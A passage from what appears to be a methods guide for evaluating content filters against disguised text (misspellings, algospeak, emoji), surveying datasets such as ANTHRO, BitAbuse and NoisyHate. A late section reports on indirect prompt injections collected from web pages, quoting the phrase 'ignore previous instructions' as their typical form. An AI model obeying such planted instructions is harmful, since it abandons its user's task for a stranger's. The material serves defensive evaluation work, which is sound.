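TextBugger's misspellings turned up much more often than those of the other two in both places, which makes sense because people have long made some of the same edits online, such as writing a zero for an "o". Hardly any of the misspellings from the other two turned up.

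The columns can't be compared with each other, because Le and colleagues used different word lists and thresholds for the two. The sevenfold gap therefore doesn't show that Reddit users misspell words the way TextBugger does while news commenters don't. TextBugger's coverage also depends on which words the evaluator tries, how much text there is to search and what counts as a match, so it shouldn't be quoted as a fixed property of the program.

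Coverage also depends on how many different strings a generator can make. With up to twenty look-alikes per character, VIPER can turn a five-letter word into more than four million strings, and people who put accents on an insult will only ever have written a handful of them. Low coverage here shows that VIPER's exact strings are rare, but not that nobody disguises words with accents. Testing that would require a search for accented insults of any form.

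ANTHRO's coverage was higher than TextBugger's in both places. Part of that lead arises because Le and colleagues mined ANTHRO's spellings from similar text. A fairer comparison would use text from a platform or period that ANTHRO had not drawn on.

### What this did to the scores of defences

As an attack, ANTHRO works much like TextBugger, but it tries the collected spellings of each important word. Le and colleagues report success rates of around 83% against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa, a retrained version of BERT.

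They then put three normalisers in front of the classifiers. One strips accents, one replaces look-alike characters and one corrects misspellings. Without any of them, VIPER succeeded against RoBERTa about 100% of the time. Stripping accents alone cut that to between 5% and 17%. With all three normalisers, TextBugger still succeeded 66.3% of the time on average and ANTHRO 73.7%.

A team that tested only with VIPER would have concluded that a few lines of code for removing accents had solved most of the problem. This is a real example of what happened with the invented Defence A, which did well because the test was full of accents. TextBugger makes up its misspellings and ANTHRO copies them from people, but their results were only about seven points apart. For this question, a test with TextBugger would have led to much the same decision about the normalisers. Poor coverage is a reason to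 distrust a generator, but it isn't enough to predict how far off the score will be.

Human spellings can also make a defence look stronger than it is. Le and colleagues built a defence that classifies text by how the words sound. It resisted ANTHRO well but failed once they mixed in TextBugger's edits. This is probably because ANTHRO only collects spellings with the same sound code as the original, so its attacks barely change the input to a sound-based defence. TextBugger has no such restriction. When it turns "democrats" into "demorcats", the consonants change order, which changes the code. The scores of the Korean detectors from *PHISH in MESH* may also be inflated, because their test attacks were sound-alikes too.

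ANTHRO is also less "real" than its paper's title suggests. *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025), a survey, separates natural misspellings, which occur in actual text, from hybrid ones, which a program takes from a list of real misspellings and inserts into correct sentences. By that definition ANTHRO's attacks are hybrid, and so is NoisyHate, a later test set that reuses its words. People wrote the spellings, but a program selected the sentences and the words to replace in order to make models perform worse.

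It is hard to say how much searching for effective misspellings matters, though CRYPTEXT gives a hint. Its perturbation tool replaces randomly chosen words with random human spellings, without any search. At the 25% setting, this lowered the accuracy of Perspective, Google's toxicity scorer, by nearly 10%. That is far below the success rates of 83% and 91%, but the classifiers and measures also differ, so the search can explain only part of the gap.

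Training on human spellings seems to help. Le and colleagues (2022) found that a BERT model trained on ANTHRO's output handled human-written variations of toxic text better than Perspective did.

### Whether people find the misspellings natural

Le and colleagues also asked lay and professional judges to compare ANTHRO with TextBugger. ANTHRO scored 50% higher on preserving meaning and 40% higher on "stealthiness", which here means that the text passes for human writing.

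Judging whether a misspelling looks natural complements the coverage check, because a misspelling can look natural even if nobody has written it. Newer work on typos relies on such judgements. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) presents MulTypo, a typo generator tested in twelve languages, and has a language model rate typos from MulTypo and a cruder generator as natural or unnatural. In English, the model rated MulTypo's typos natural nearly twice as often as the other generator's, but in Arabic there was no significant difference. A model's ratings are easy to collect, but they are less direct evidence than a person's judgement, which is itself less direct than finding the misspelling in a real comment.

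### What people do that the generators don't

Le and colleagues (2023) describe several habits that distinguish human-written perturbations from generated ones. The most distinctive is adding a second meaning, as in "democRATs" and "repubLIEcans", where the capitals pick out a shorter word that adds an insult to a neutral name. People also repeat letters ("dirrrty"), break words with a hyphen ("mus-lim", "vac-cine") and swap letters for others that sound the same ("demokRATs"). The paper's examples of hyphenated names of religions and nationalities often came from bullying or racist posts.

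It would be easy to program a generator to add hyphens or repeat letters. Adding a second meaning is harder, because the program would have to find a shorter word inside the original and determine whether it insults the target in that context. "Rat" works as an insult in "democrats" because the writer and readers are already arguing about politics. Le and colleagues (2023) doubt that an algorithm could systematically reproduce everything people do, because there are often no fixed rules to copy.

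Normalising these spellings can also change what a text means. A normaliser that turns "repubLIEcans" into "republicans" does what its developers intended, but it also deletes the accusation of lying. A classifier that ignores capitals cannot detect the "RAT" in "democRATs". In both cases the classifier processes a milder text than the one readers saw. An evaluator who treats the normalised version as equivalent may record a successful repair when the defence has removed the only hostile part of the message.

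The spelling can itself be a sign of hostility. Le and colleagues (2023) searched Twitter in November 2021 with ordinary keywords, and then again with the perturbed spellings added:

| Keyword | Negative tweets, ordinary spelling | Negative tweets, perturbed spellings added |
|---|---|---|
| democrats | 67% | 87% |
| republicans | 66% | 84% |
| vaccine | 46% | 61% |

Test data collected by searching for correctly spelt words will therefore be milder than needed. But negative tweets aren't necessarily harmful, and most of those with a misspelt "vaccine" opposed mandates or raised concerns about safety and effectiveness. Probably few of these writers were trying to hide from a filter, since nobody needs to disguise the word "democrats". The spelling "suic1de", which the paper also quotes, does look like an attempt to avoid moderation.

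### Coded vocabulary

All the perturbations so far leave the original word recognisable, but many people who worry about moderation use a different word altogether. This is called algospeak, from "algorithm" and "speak". *Stronger Together* (2025) gives the examples "unalive" for "kill", "seggs" for "sex" and "opposite of love" for "hate". It distinguishes algospeak from dog whistles, which are coded political phrases that appeal to one group without provoking another. Algospeak, by contrast, is meant to be understood by a broad human audience and missed only by the software, according to *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open*.

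"Seggs" is close enough to "sex" to count as a misspelling. "Unalive" isn't, and no amount of swapping letters in "kill" will produce it.

Two studies from 2026 give some idea of how much disguise lies outside spelling. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome*, studied abuse in communities around otome games, which are romance games aimed mainly at women. From toxic Reddit posts they extracted 606 different words that a language model had identified as toxic. Slang and memes made up 16.17% of these, abbreviations 5.11% and emoji 1.16%. Words with substituted characters, the speciality of most generators, made up 0.33%, which is two words out of 606. (On the Chinese platform Weibo the figure was 5.03%.)

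That 0.33% is almost certainly too low. Zhang and colleagues point out that they started from posts a detector had flagged, so disguised words that evaded it are missing. Their method also kept only unbroken runs of two or more letters from English posts. A spelling like "!d10t" would have been split into single letters and discarded, whereas "shyt", one of their examples, was kept. They also counted each word once, however often people used it. The study is good evidence that slang matters in this community, but it doesn't show that character substitution is unimportant.

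In *Beyond Surface Forms*, Firoozfar, Abolhasani and colleagues (2026) had two annotators read 2,000 posts from TikTok and Bluesky and mark any coded expression, whatever its form. They found at least one in 896 of the posts (44.8%). The table gives the seven most common kinds of coded expression and the share of posts of each kind that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 recognised as coded, both with a basic prompt and with one that described all the kinds in the study.

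| Kind of disguise | Posts | Detected, basic prompt | Detected, full prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound-alikes ("not see" for "Nazi") | 331 | 64.7% | 76.4% |
| Abbreviated or shortened words | 240 | 59.2% | 72.1% |
| Altered letters ("w33d") | 151 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Euphemism and deliberate vagueness | 135 | 65.2% | 76.3% |
| Ordinary words or numbers with a coded meaning | 128 | 56.2% | 71.1% |
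| Emoji and symbols | 72 | 83.3% | 93.1% |
| Ciphers and similar codes | 63 | 58.7% | 95.2% |

A post can appear in more than one row, but altered letters and sound-alikes together account for at most 482 of the 896 posts, so at least 414 (46%) used neither. A test made up of misspellings would have left out those posts and concentrated on one of the kinds that GPT-5.4 handled best.

Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately included many posts with terms known from earlier studies, which favours established codes over new ones, so the numbers in the second column aren't rates for TikTok or Bluesky. "Detected" means only that the model noticed coded language, since the annotators did not label posts as harmful or harmless. The full prompt improved detection, but it also raised the share of ordinary posts that GPT-5.4 wrongly marked as coded, from 6.7% with the basic prompt to 10.0%.

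About 15% of the 1,737 coded expressions combined two or more kinds of disguise. Most generators in published tests apply one kind of change to a word at a time, so they would not produce these expressions even if they included every kind of change involved.

*Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* allows a direct comparison of code words and misspellings. It disguised up to five words in each of twenty false statements about COVID-19. Half the statements got through after about 1.7 to 3.7 code words, depending on the model. When words were respelt as non-words instead, six of the seven models let through fewer than half the statements with up to five changes.

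Code words were also harder to understand. When a statement contained a single code word, GPT-4o-mini worked out the original word in only 40% of cases. But the researchers had made up the disguises themselves, so no community already knew the code words. A phrase that has circulated for months would be easier for its readers to understand, and possibly for the model too.

### Emoji

Emoji can replace a word, as in a few of the posts that Firoozfar and colleagues collected, but in most abusive messages they seem to have other roles. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Language of Harm*, had GPT-4 classify the role of every emoji in 9,285 offensive tweets from 2019. Few of the emoji were offensive in themselves. Most strengthened the insult, softened it or were unrelated to it, and the same emoji often appeared in all three roles.

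Zhou and colleagues also measured how many of 1,000 tweets containing each common emoji were offensive. Their top category starts at 30%, so most tweets containing an emoji in that category could be harmless. This makes emoji a poor fit for generators that work by substitution. A program that swaps "rat" for a rat emoji tests one use of emoji but doesn't test sarcasm, which may depend on a smiling face at the end of an otherwise polite sentence.

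The study probably understates how often emoji alone make a tweet offensive. GPT-4 was given only tweets that a text classifier had already rated offensive, and the classifier could easily have missed a tweet with harmless words and an abusive emoji.

### Why people disguise words

People who write perturbed text often mean no harm, which matters when testing a content filter. BBC News' *The words you can't say on the internet* (2025) reports that many users change their language because they think social media companies keep a secret list of forbidden words. YouTube, Meta and TikTok deny having such a list, but the belief leads people to write "unalived" in posts that no filter would have removed.

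News organisations also disguise words to avoid being flagged. In *Euphemisms and alternative spellings of sex and drugs can get around TikTok's content moderation system*, an audience manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle says that videos about drug policy or extremism sometimes get flagged almost immediately, so her team uses symbols, numbers and asterisks rather than euphemisms, which can be specific to one language or group. Generators use the same character substitutions to imitate attackers, but the broadcaster's text is innocent.

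Some words used to evade filters later become ordinary vocabulary. A linguist interviewed in WILL's *From cool to selfie to slay* cites a Seattle museum's statement that Kurt Cobain had "unalived himself" and school essays on Hamlet that use the same verb. A filter that treated "unalive" as evidence of evasion would now flag those essays.

Coded terms also have harmful uses. *Exploring Mental Health Content Moderation and Well-Being Tools on Social Media Platforms* found that coded mental-health terms got past moderation on TikTok, Tumblr and Instagram. On Tellmi, a support app with human moderators, one such term led only to harmless posts. VOX-Pol's *Use of Coded Language by Far-Right Extremists Online* (2025) describes far-right TikTok accounts that use emoji, numbers and symbols partly to avoid moderation and partly to mark who belongs to the group, a motive that would remain without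 moderation. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue's *Lexical laundering* (2026) traces antisemitic slang from the forum 4chan into mainstream feeds, where it keeps its original meaning. So a term can reach new readers while a fixed list of code words goes out of date.

### How to check a generator

An evaluator with access to messages from the relevant platform can do a useful check in a few days, without building a new 18-million-text database.

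1. Collect text from the platform, language and period that the defence will face. If the generator uses human spellings, as ANTHRO does, the text must be newer than its sources or come from somewhere else. Keep capitals, symbols, spaces and emoji, because ordinary text cleaning removes many of the perturbations.

2. Fix the list of words before looking at any results, and run the generator on them with the settings of the actual test. Draw a random sample from the output, with repeats. If the generator writes "idi0t" in half of its attacks, that spelling should make up about half of the sample.

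3. Search for the exact strings, and decide beforehand how many times a string has to occur to count. To compare two platforms or generators, use the same words, the same threshold and the same amount of text for both.

4. Read a sample of the matches in context. Some will be names, foreign words or other English words, like the "thee" that ANTHRO's method pairs with "the". Skip the search for code words that are also ordinary words. "Accountant" can stand for "sex worker", as Firoozfar and colleagues note, but finding "accountant" in a million posts proves nothing.

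5. Report a margin of error. If 60 of 400 sampled outputs turn up, coverage is 15%, give or take about 3.5 points. If none of 100 turn up, coverage could still be as high as 3%.

6. Find out what a good result would look like. Split the human text in two, pick out the perturbed words in one half by hand and see how many also occur in the other. People invent new spellings all the time, so this share will be well under 100%. If it is 40%, a generator with 30% coverage is doing rather well.

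7. Turn the question round. Take the perturbed words that a person picked out in step 6 and count how many the generator could have produced. This is the reverse of coverage, and for judging a defence it is often the more useful of the two.

Sorting the words from step 6 by type takes little extra work. Sorting only the words from harmful messages also gives a first estimate of the perturbation mix, the pₖ in the error formula.

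### What coverage leaves out

A generator that only replaced "suicide" with "suic1de" would have 100% coverage but be nearly useless, so coverage means little without the reverse share. If a reader picks out 200 perturbed words from real harmful messages and the generator could have made 50 of them, the reverse share is 25%. The other 150 words would never appear in the test, even if people really do write everything the generator produces.

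Coverage also doesn't account for frequency. A spelling that one person used once counts the same as one that appears in thousands of messages, unless the threshold excludes it. Two generators could both have 50% coverage even if one reproduces the most common disguises and the other reproduces rare ones. Counting how often each match occurs helps, but the counts come from messages that stayed online, so spellings that the platform's filter already catches will look rarer than they are among the messages people try to send.

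A match also doesn't show why someone wrote the word. "Idoit" might come from an attacker, a fast typist or a friend making a joke. To learn how often people use the misspelling to get abuse past a filter, an evaluator needs the whole message and some evidence that the sender meant harm.

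## Collecting attacks from real attackers

An authentic attack sample is a complete message from a real attacker, unaltered except for the removal of personal data. It shows which words the attacker disguised and which they left unchanged, in the context of the full message. Evaluators can get such samples, or close approximations, in five ways.

| Route | What it captures | What it misses | Main cost |
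|---|---|---|---|
| Mining public posts | Disguises in everyday use | Removed posts and private messages | Reading many harmless posts to find a few attacks |
| Reports from victims or users | Private attacks that got through | Attacks that a filter blocked or nobody reported | Removing duplicates, restoring clean text |
| A platform's moderation records | Blocked and removed messages | Attacks that nobody noticed | Access, which outsiders rarely get |
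| People paid or invited to attack | New attacks on a chosen model | Real attackers' aims and habits | Wages, training and checking |
| Observing the open web | Attacks in place on live pages | Pages behind logins, unfamiliar wording | Computing, storage and checking |

People paid to attack a model aren't real attackers, so their messages don't count as authentic samples. But those messages may be the only attacks available before a filter goes live.

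### Mining public posts

Public posts are usually the easiest to get but hard to search without bias. A search for known disguises misses unfamiliar ones, and a classifier misses posts it can't classify correctly, which is how the otome study lost disguised words. Reading a random sample avoids both problems but takes a lot of work. If one post in 500 is a disguised attack, finding 200 attacks means reading about 100,000 posts. A workable compromise is to search for likely posts and also read a small random sample of the rest to estimate how much the search missed. None of these methods recovers posts the platform had already removed.

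A test set can also lose much of its authenticity after its text has been mined. *NoisyHate* (Ye, Le and Lee, 2025) presents a dataset of human-written, human-verified perturbations. The figures below come from the 2023 preprint, so anyone quoting them should check the 2025 ICWSM version.

Ye and colleagues started with existing comments and removed unusual spellings from them. A model then chose one word in each comment, and they replaced it with a human spelling from ANTHRO's collection. This produced 2,120 sentences for crowd workers to check. After the researchers discarded the work of people who failed attention checks (questions that catch careless workers), 1,707 sentences remained, of which 1,339 made it into the final set.

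NoisyHate therefore contains real spellings in artificial messages. Clearing the comments first gave every sentence the clean version that a before-and-after comparison needs, but it also removed any disguises the commenters had used themselves. Ye and colleagues also sampled rare types of perturbation more often than common ones, so the mix differs from the one found online.

Google's Perspective had an accuracy of 0.814 on the clean sentences and 0.672 on the perturbed ones, with 0.5 as the threshold for calling a comment toxic. The drop is good evidence that human spellings can mislead Perspective, but a poor estimate of how often they do. The model may have picked a more damaging word than a hurried writer would, which would make the drop too large. Changing only one word could make it too small, because a real sender may disguise several. The extra weight on rare types could push the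 figure up or down.

### Reports from victims

*BitAbuse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) got much closer to authentic attacks. It used reports from Bitcoin Abuse, a website where people reporting bitcoin fraud mask the personal information in the emails they received and then paste them in. The paper's examples are mostly extortion emails, in which the sender claims to have an embarrassing video and threatens to send it to the recipient's contacts unless paid in bitcoin.

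| Stage | Number left |
|---|---|
| Reported emails, May 2017 to January 2022 | 262,258 emails |
| After a classifier removed non-English ones | 178,054 emails |
| After splitting the emails up | 326,732 sentences |
| After removing junk by hand | 325,580 sentences |
| Sentences disguised with look-alike characters | 26,591 sentences |

The language classifier probably removed some disguised sentences. It correctly classified 99.28% of 1,660 test emails, but it might mistake a heavily disguised English email for one in a foreign language. If such emails are rare, losing most of them would barely change the overall accuracy.

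Lee and colleagues also identified disguised sentences by searching for characters outside ASCII, the basic set on an English keyboard, and then reviewing the results by hand. A spelling like "b1tcoin" uses only ASCII characters, so unless a reviewer caught it, it would have been counted among the 298,989 supposedly undisguised sentences. The cleaning script removed emoji and some invisible characters as well. Anyone building a similar dataset should keep an untouched copy of each message, because later evaluators may need the removed characters.

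The reports didn't include clean versions, so annotators had to write them. To save time, they worked on words instead of sentences. The 26,591 sentences contain 261,460 disguised words, but only 37,726 different ones. Annotators gave each different word its standard spelling once, checking the original text if the word was unclear on its own, and Lee and colleagues then applied these spellings throughout. This cut the number of decisions by about 86%. However, if a disguised word stood for different words in different places, the single spelling would be wrong in some of them.

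### How the real emails differed from generated ones

Lee and colleagues added synthetic examples by running VIPER on the 298,989 undisguised sentences, replacing characters with a probability of 0.2. They called the result BitViper, the real disguised sentences BitCore, and the two together BitAbuse. About 92% of BitAbuse is synthetic, so a score on the whole set mostly reflects performance against VIPER.

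| | Real (BitCore) | Synthetic (BitViper) |
|---|---|---|
| Share of words altered | 58% | 58% |
| Share of characters altered | 26% | 20% |
| Different replacement characters | 317 | 525 |
| Different altered words | 37,726 | 1,126,986 |

The published totals also show that the two sets overlap little. Together they contain 706 different replacement characters, but their separate counts, 317 and 525, add up to 842. So 136 characters are in both, fewer than half of those that real senders used. The same subtraction for altered words leaves 4,501 in both. Real senders used 0.4% of VIPER's distinct spellings, and VIPER produced 12% of theirs. The overlap is this small even though VIPER altered sentences from the same collection of emails, and more than ten times as many.

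The real sentences also differ from VIPER's in the share of characters replaced. VIPER changes characters at a fixed rate, so its sentences cluster around one level. The real sentences cluster around three levels, with about 8%, 33% or 67% of characters replaced. Senders mostly put accents on vowels at the lowest level, used Greek letters at the middle one, and mixed letters from many scripts at the highest.

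Such regular patterns suggest that at least some of the senders used programs of their own. An authentic attack sample can therefore contain synthetic perturbations. A sample is authentic if a real attacker sent it, so an evaluator shouldn't reject a message for looking machine-made.

Lee and colleagues then tested five normalisers, measuring the share of words that each one restored correctly:

| Normaliser | Real | Synthetic |
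|---|---|---|
| Table of look-alike characters | 55.2% | 33.7% |
| Character recognition from images | 65.3% | 31.8% |
| Spell-checker | 89.1% | 71.3% |
| GPT-4o mini, prompt only | 71.7% | 50.3% |
| Character BERT, trained on the dataset | 99.8% | 95.3% |

The synthetic text made all five normalisers look weaker than they were on real emails, though it might not have at a lower replacement rate. The top three finished in the same order on both sets, so an evaluator would have picked the same normaliser using either one.

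Character BERT, a language model that works letter by letter, probably did so well partly because the real emails are repetitive. When Lee and colleagues trained it on 1% of the real sentences (about 266), it restored 97.0% of words. With 1% of the synthetic sentences (about 2,990), it restored 53.2%. Extortion emails go out in bulk and several victims may report the same one, so a random split is likely to put near-copies in both the training and test data. The regular patterns of replacement would also help. The 99.8% is therefore best taken as accuracy on campaigns already represented in the training data.

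Lee and colleagues trained and tested Character BERT on the same dataset each time, so the results don't show how well a normaliser trained only on VIPER's output would work on real emails. That would have been the most useful test of whether synthetic training data is good enough.

### Moderation records

BitAbuse contains only emails that recipients reported, so it omits those that a spam filter blocked or that recipients deleted without reporting. A platform's moderation records have roughly the opposite gap, because they omit attacks that neither the filter nor the moderators caught.

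Suppose attackers send 1,000 messages, half with repeated letters and half with sound-alike spellings. The existing filter blocks 90% of the first kind and 50% of the second.

| | Repeated letters | Sound-alikes |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 500 (50%) | 500 (50%) |
| Blocked | 450 (64%) | 250 (36%) |
| Delivered | 50 (17%) | 250 (83%) |

Someone studying the blocked messages would conclude that repeated letters are the main problem, but someone studying victims' reports would conclude that they are not. The existing filter, whose true recall is 70%, would have a recall of 100% on the blocked messages and 0% on the delivered ones. A new filter that works much like the old one would also score well on the blocked messages and badly on the delivered ones.

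Combining the two sets solves this only if the evaluator knows what share of delivered attacks users report. If they report one in ten, each report has to count ten times. The platform can estimate this share by having reviewers read a random sample of delivered messages, which is the only way to find attacks that neither the filter nor any user noticed.

Moderation records also mix deliberate attacks with accidental typos. *Data Driven Mitigation of Adversarial Text Perturbation*, from Facebook's research site, notes that classifiers have trouble with both, and gives the example of engagement bait, posts that push people to like or share them. A record that such a post was removed doesn't show whether its author misspelt a word on purpose.

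### People paid or invited to attack

The best-known dataset of this kind is DynaHate, from 2021. Trained annotators wrote messages meant to fool a hate-speech classifier, and the researchers retrained the classifier on those messages before the next round. Four rounds produced around 40,000 entries. *Hatemoji* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) presents a similar adversarial dataset for hate expressed with emoji, along with a test suite of 3,930 short statements.

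Annotators can invent attacks that no generator has rules for. Unlike real attackers, though, they have no victim to reach, so they may write messages that fool the model but that nobody would send, and they can see whether each attempt worked and try again. Keeping only the successful attempts biases the dataset, as it does with generated attacks, so researchers should save the failed ones too. Because the annotators were working against one particular model, an entry that fooled a classifier in 2021 may be easy for a current one.

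An evaluator can also ask people how they would disguise a message without having them attack a system. In *Analyzing the Real Vulnerability of Hate Speech Detection Systems*, Aggarwal and Zesch (2022) asked people which words they would obfuscate in a post, then tested these choices on four datasets with twelve obfuscation methods. The detectors were almost as vulnerable when people chose the words as when the attack had full access to the model's internals, and much more vulnerable than when the words came from a general dictionary.

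People seem to have a good idea of which word matters even without a confidence score, so it matters less that a model chose the words in NoisyHate. Their choices don't show how often real senders choose so carefully, because a person who has to mark the words worth hiding will think more than someone posting in anger.

### Attacks observed on the open web

Web pages can contain prompt injections, which are pieces of text meant to give new instructions to an AI system that reads the page. Collecting them raises many of the same problems as collecting disguised abuse or fraud. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The search covered 1.2 billion addresses and took about four weeks on 50 parallel workers.

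They first compiled phrases typical of prompt injections from earlier research and public reports, then added similarly worded variants, for a total of 3,963. These phrases matched 27,860 passages in the archive. Checking cut this to 12,075, because many matches were in tutorials, documentation or news articles about prompt injection. Two services that scan internet-connected machines supplied another 3,312 confirmed cases. In Common Crawl, about eight pages in a million contained a confirmed injection, so reading pages at random would have found very few.

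Many of the phrases Khodayari and colleagues searched for were variants of "ignore previous instructions", so they were bound to find mostly direct instructions to the AI system to drop its task and do something else. They report that 99% of the injections were of this type, and acknowledge that the search may miss indirect, obfuscated or non-English wording. The 99% describes what the search found, so it shouldn't be used to set the proportions of attack types in a test, the way a perturbation mix would be.

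Repetition also makes the attacks hard to count. Of the 15,387 cases, 95% come from 54 templates. One template appears on 1,463 pages but only two hosts (roughly, websites), and another on 1,019 pages across 1,018 hosts. The number of pages is useful for estimating how often a crawler will encounter an injection, while the number of hosts is closer to the number of people who decided to use one. For a varied test set, it makes sense to sample templates first and then take a few examples of each.

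Even a confirmed injection may not be malicious. Khodayari and colleagues classified 4,093 cases as attempts to protect personal or copyrighted content, 3,096 as attempts to identify bots, and only 13 as attempts to extract secret information, though a case could have more than one purpose. A test set that labels all these cases as attacks would penalise a defence for failing to flag a site owner's request not to copy the page.

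When Khodayari and colleagues reloaded the pages in January 2026, about a third of the injections in ordinary page elements had gone, so collectors have to save a page when they find it. They should save the server's complete response, because around 70% of all the cases were in parts that browsers never display.

A single snapshot also over-represents attacks that stay online longer. An attack that stays up for a year is twelve times as likely to be online on a given day as one that stays up for a month. Khodayari and colleagues found that 65.8% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier had contained an injection then too. But they started from pages that had an injection in October 2025, so injections that appeared and were removed earlier in the year don't lower that figure.

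Repeated scans can at least show changes. Google also searched Common Crawl, and noted that the crawl leaves out most social media because it skips pages behind logins. According to SecurityWeek, the company looked for known patterns, then used its Gemini model and human reviewers to remove false positives. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. That figure would not include attackers who switched to new wording in those months.

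### Recording how the samples were chosen

Taking extra examples of rare attacks, as NoisyHate does, is often sensible, but the evaluator has to record how many examples there were to choose from so that the results can be reweighted later.

Imagine a collection of 9,000 attacks with altered letters and 1,000 with code words. An evaluator picks 200 of each, and a filter flags 90% of the first group and 50% of the second. The plain average is 70%. But each altered-letter attack in the sample stands for 45 in the collection and each code-word attack for five, so recall on the whole collection is

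(45 × 180 + 5 × 100) ÷ (45 × 200 + 5 × 200) = 0.86

In general, each sample gets a weight of one divided by its chance of selection. Recall is then the total weight of the flagged attacks divided by the total weight of all attacks.

With oversampling, the 95% margin of error on overall recall here is about 3.8 points, only slightly wider than the 3.2 points for 400 attacks picked in proportion to their numbers. The margin for code words alone falls from about 15 points to 7.

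Weights can only correct for attacks that had some chance of selection. No weighting of public posts will bring back private messages, and no weighting of the BitAbuse emails will make up for the ones that a spam filter blocked. It helps to write down, for every sample:

- the route, the platform and the date
- the search terms or classifier that found it, and how many candidates they returned
- its chance of selection within its group
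- how many near-identical copies there were, and which campaign they seem to belong to
- whether any filter had already acted on it

The evaluator should also record how many candidates were rejected and why. If annotators threw out 300 messages because they couldn't read them, the remaining ones will be easier than average.

### Annotating the messages

At least two people should label each message independently, starting with the sender's intent. Intent is best split into two questions, whether the message is harmful and whether the sender altered it to avoid a filter. The answers can differ, since a joke between friends can contain a disguised insult and a threat can contain an accidental typo. Useful evidence of evasion includes earlier versions of the same message that a filter blocked, or altered spellings that occur only in the incriminating words. The spelling pattern isn't reliable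 by itself, because the words that senders disguised most often in BitAbuse were ones like "you", "your" and "to", which are among the most common in English.

Next, the annotators write the clean text. They should undo the perturbation and leave everything else alone, including bad grammar and slang that isn't a disguise. If a spelling adds a meaning, as "repubLIEcans" does, they should note what the clean version loses. If two annotators restore a message differently and both versions make sense, keeping both is better than forcing a choice.

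A language model can produce a first draft, but it may refuse. GPT-4o mini refused about 13% of the BitAbuse texts. Newer models may refuse less often, but the refused messages are likely to be the nastiest ones, so dropping them would make the test milder.

The annotators then label each altered word separately with one or more types of perturbation, since a single label would misrecord expressions that combine several kinds of disguise.

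Agreement should be measured before the annotators discuss their answers, and separately for each question. The raw percentage can be misleading when one answer is much more common than the other. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two annotators each label 80% of messages as evasion, they would agree on 68% by chance (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An observed agreement of 84% then gives a kappa of (0.84 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.5, only halfway between chance and perfect agreement. A simpler measure is enough for the clean text, such as the share of messages that both annotators restored identically.

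Khodayari and colleagues saved labour by having two reviewers label separate parts of the data, with a cross-check of 200 random entries from each. They also accepted every match in the hidden headers that a server sends with a page, reasoning that such phrases have no ordinary use there. This is reasonable for headers, but it means that about half of the confirmed cases were accepted by rule rather than by a reviewer's judgement.

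Low agreement can reflect differences in annotators' experiences rather than careless work. In a survey of 17,280 people, *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* found that young adults, LGBTQ+ people and people who had been harassed were more likely than others to flag a random comment as toxic. A majority vote among annotators who have never faced harassment could therefore remove real attacks from the dataset. The individual answers are worth recording, along with some information about who gave them if the annotators consent.

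Every question needs a "cannot tell" option, because annotators who are forced to guess will add errors that look like real judgements. Messages marked "cannot tell" can still count towards the result if recall is reported as a range, which is more honest than dropping them without saying so. Suppose a filter flags 720 of 900 clear attacks, a recall of 80%, and 40 of another 100 messages that the annotators couldn't decide on. Recall would be 720 ÷ 960, or 75%, if only the 60 unflagged messages were attacks, and 760 ÷ 940, or about 81%, if only the 40 flagged ones were.

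### Privacy, annotators and release

Attack messages often contain personal data about the victim, such as a name, a phone number or an old password. Bitcoin Abuse had people mask their details before uploading an email, and Lee and colleagues' cleaning script also removed email and bitcoin addresses. Replacing each item with a placeholder of the same kind is better than deleting it, because deletion leaves a gap that the original message didn't have. Automatic tools for finding personal data won't catch everything, since a sender who disguises words may disguise a phone number too, so somebody has to check by hand. Public posts carry another risk, because anyone can find the author by putting an exact quotation into a search engine.

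Annotators may spend weeks reading threats and slurs. They should know this before they agree to the work, and they need short shifts, the right to skip a message or stop without losing pay, and someone to talk to. With the word-by-word method used for BitAbuse, people restore single words and don't have to read every threat in full, though this benefit was unplanned. The method wouldn't work for judging intent, which requires reading the whole message.

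Lee and colleagues published their data openly, while warning that criminals might use it to build better phishing tools. By contrast, the dataset for *Understanding and Detecting Hateful Content using Contrastive Learning* (2022) is restricted on Zenodo, although anyone can read its description. Restricting access also makes the messages less likely to end up in the training data of the models they are supposed to test, but it means outsiders can't easily check the results. Researchers could publish the annotation guide, the sampling record and the counts for each type, and give the messages only to other researchers who apply. Others could then reweight a score without the attacks being made public.

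## Matching the attacked, clean and innocent text

An evaluator who has collected real attacks also needs innocent text, to find out how often the filter flags harmless messages. Suppose the attacks are phishing emails and the innocent texts are film reviews, chosen because they were easy to download. A classifier could get nearly everything right on the test by looking for words like "account" and "plot", but once deployed it would flag genuine messages from banks.

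The words "account" and "plot" are shortcuts in this dataset, meaning that they predict the label for reasons unrelated to the attack. Domain consistency avoids most shortcuts. It means taking the attacked, clean and innocent texts from the same kind of source, so that only the attack distinguishes them.

Published pairings are less absurd than this one but can have the same problem. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability* (2025) combines 2,500 phishing emails from 2015 to 2024 with 2,500 legitimate ones from Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001. A model could tell many of the phishing emails from the legitimate ones by their period alone. *SOK* (2019), a review of phishing research, notes that many Enron emails have incomplete headers, which would give a classifier that reads headers another easy clue.

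*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) measured the effect of mismatched sources in Android apps rather than text. The researchers trained two malware detectors on 10,000 harmless apps from Google Play and 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese app stores. When the malicious apps also came from Google Play, recall fell from 96.4% to 84.6% for one detector and from 88.3% to 73.4% for the other. The web address play.google.com had been among the five strongest signs that an app was harmless. Some of the drop may instead be because malware on Google Play has already passed Google's checks and could be harder to detect. Accuracy fell by less than three points, so reporting only accuracy would have hidden most of the problem.

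### What has to match

| Texts to match | What they should share | What can go wrong otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| Attacked and clean | The message | Other changes count as the effect of the perturbation |
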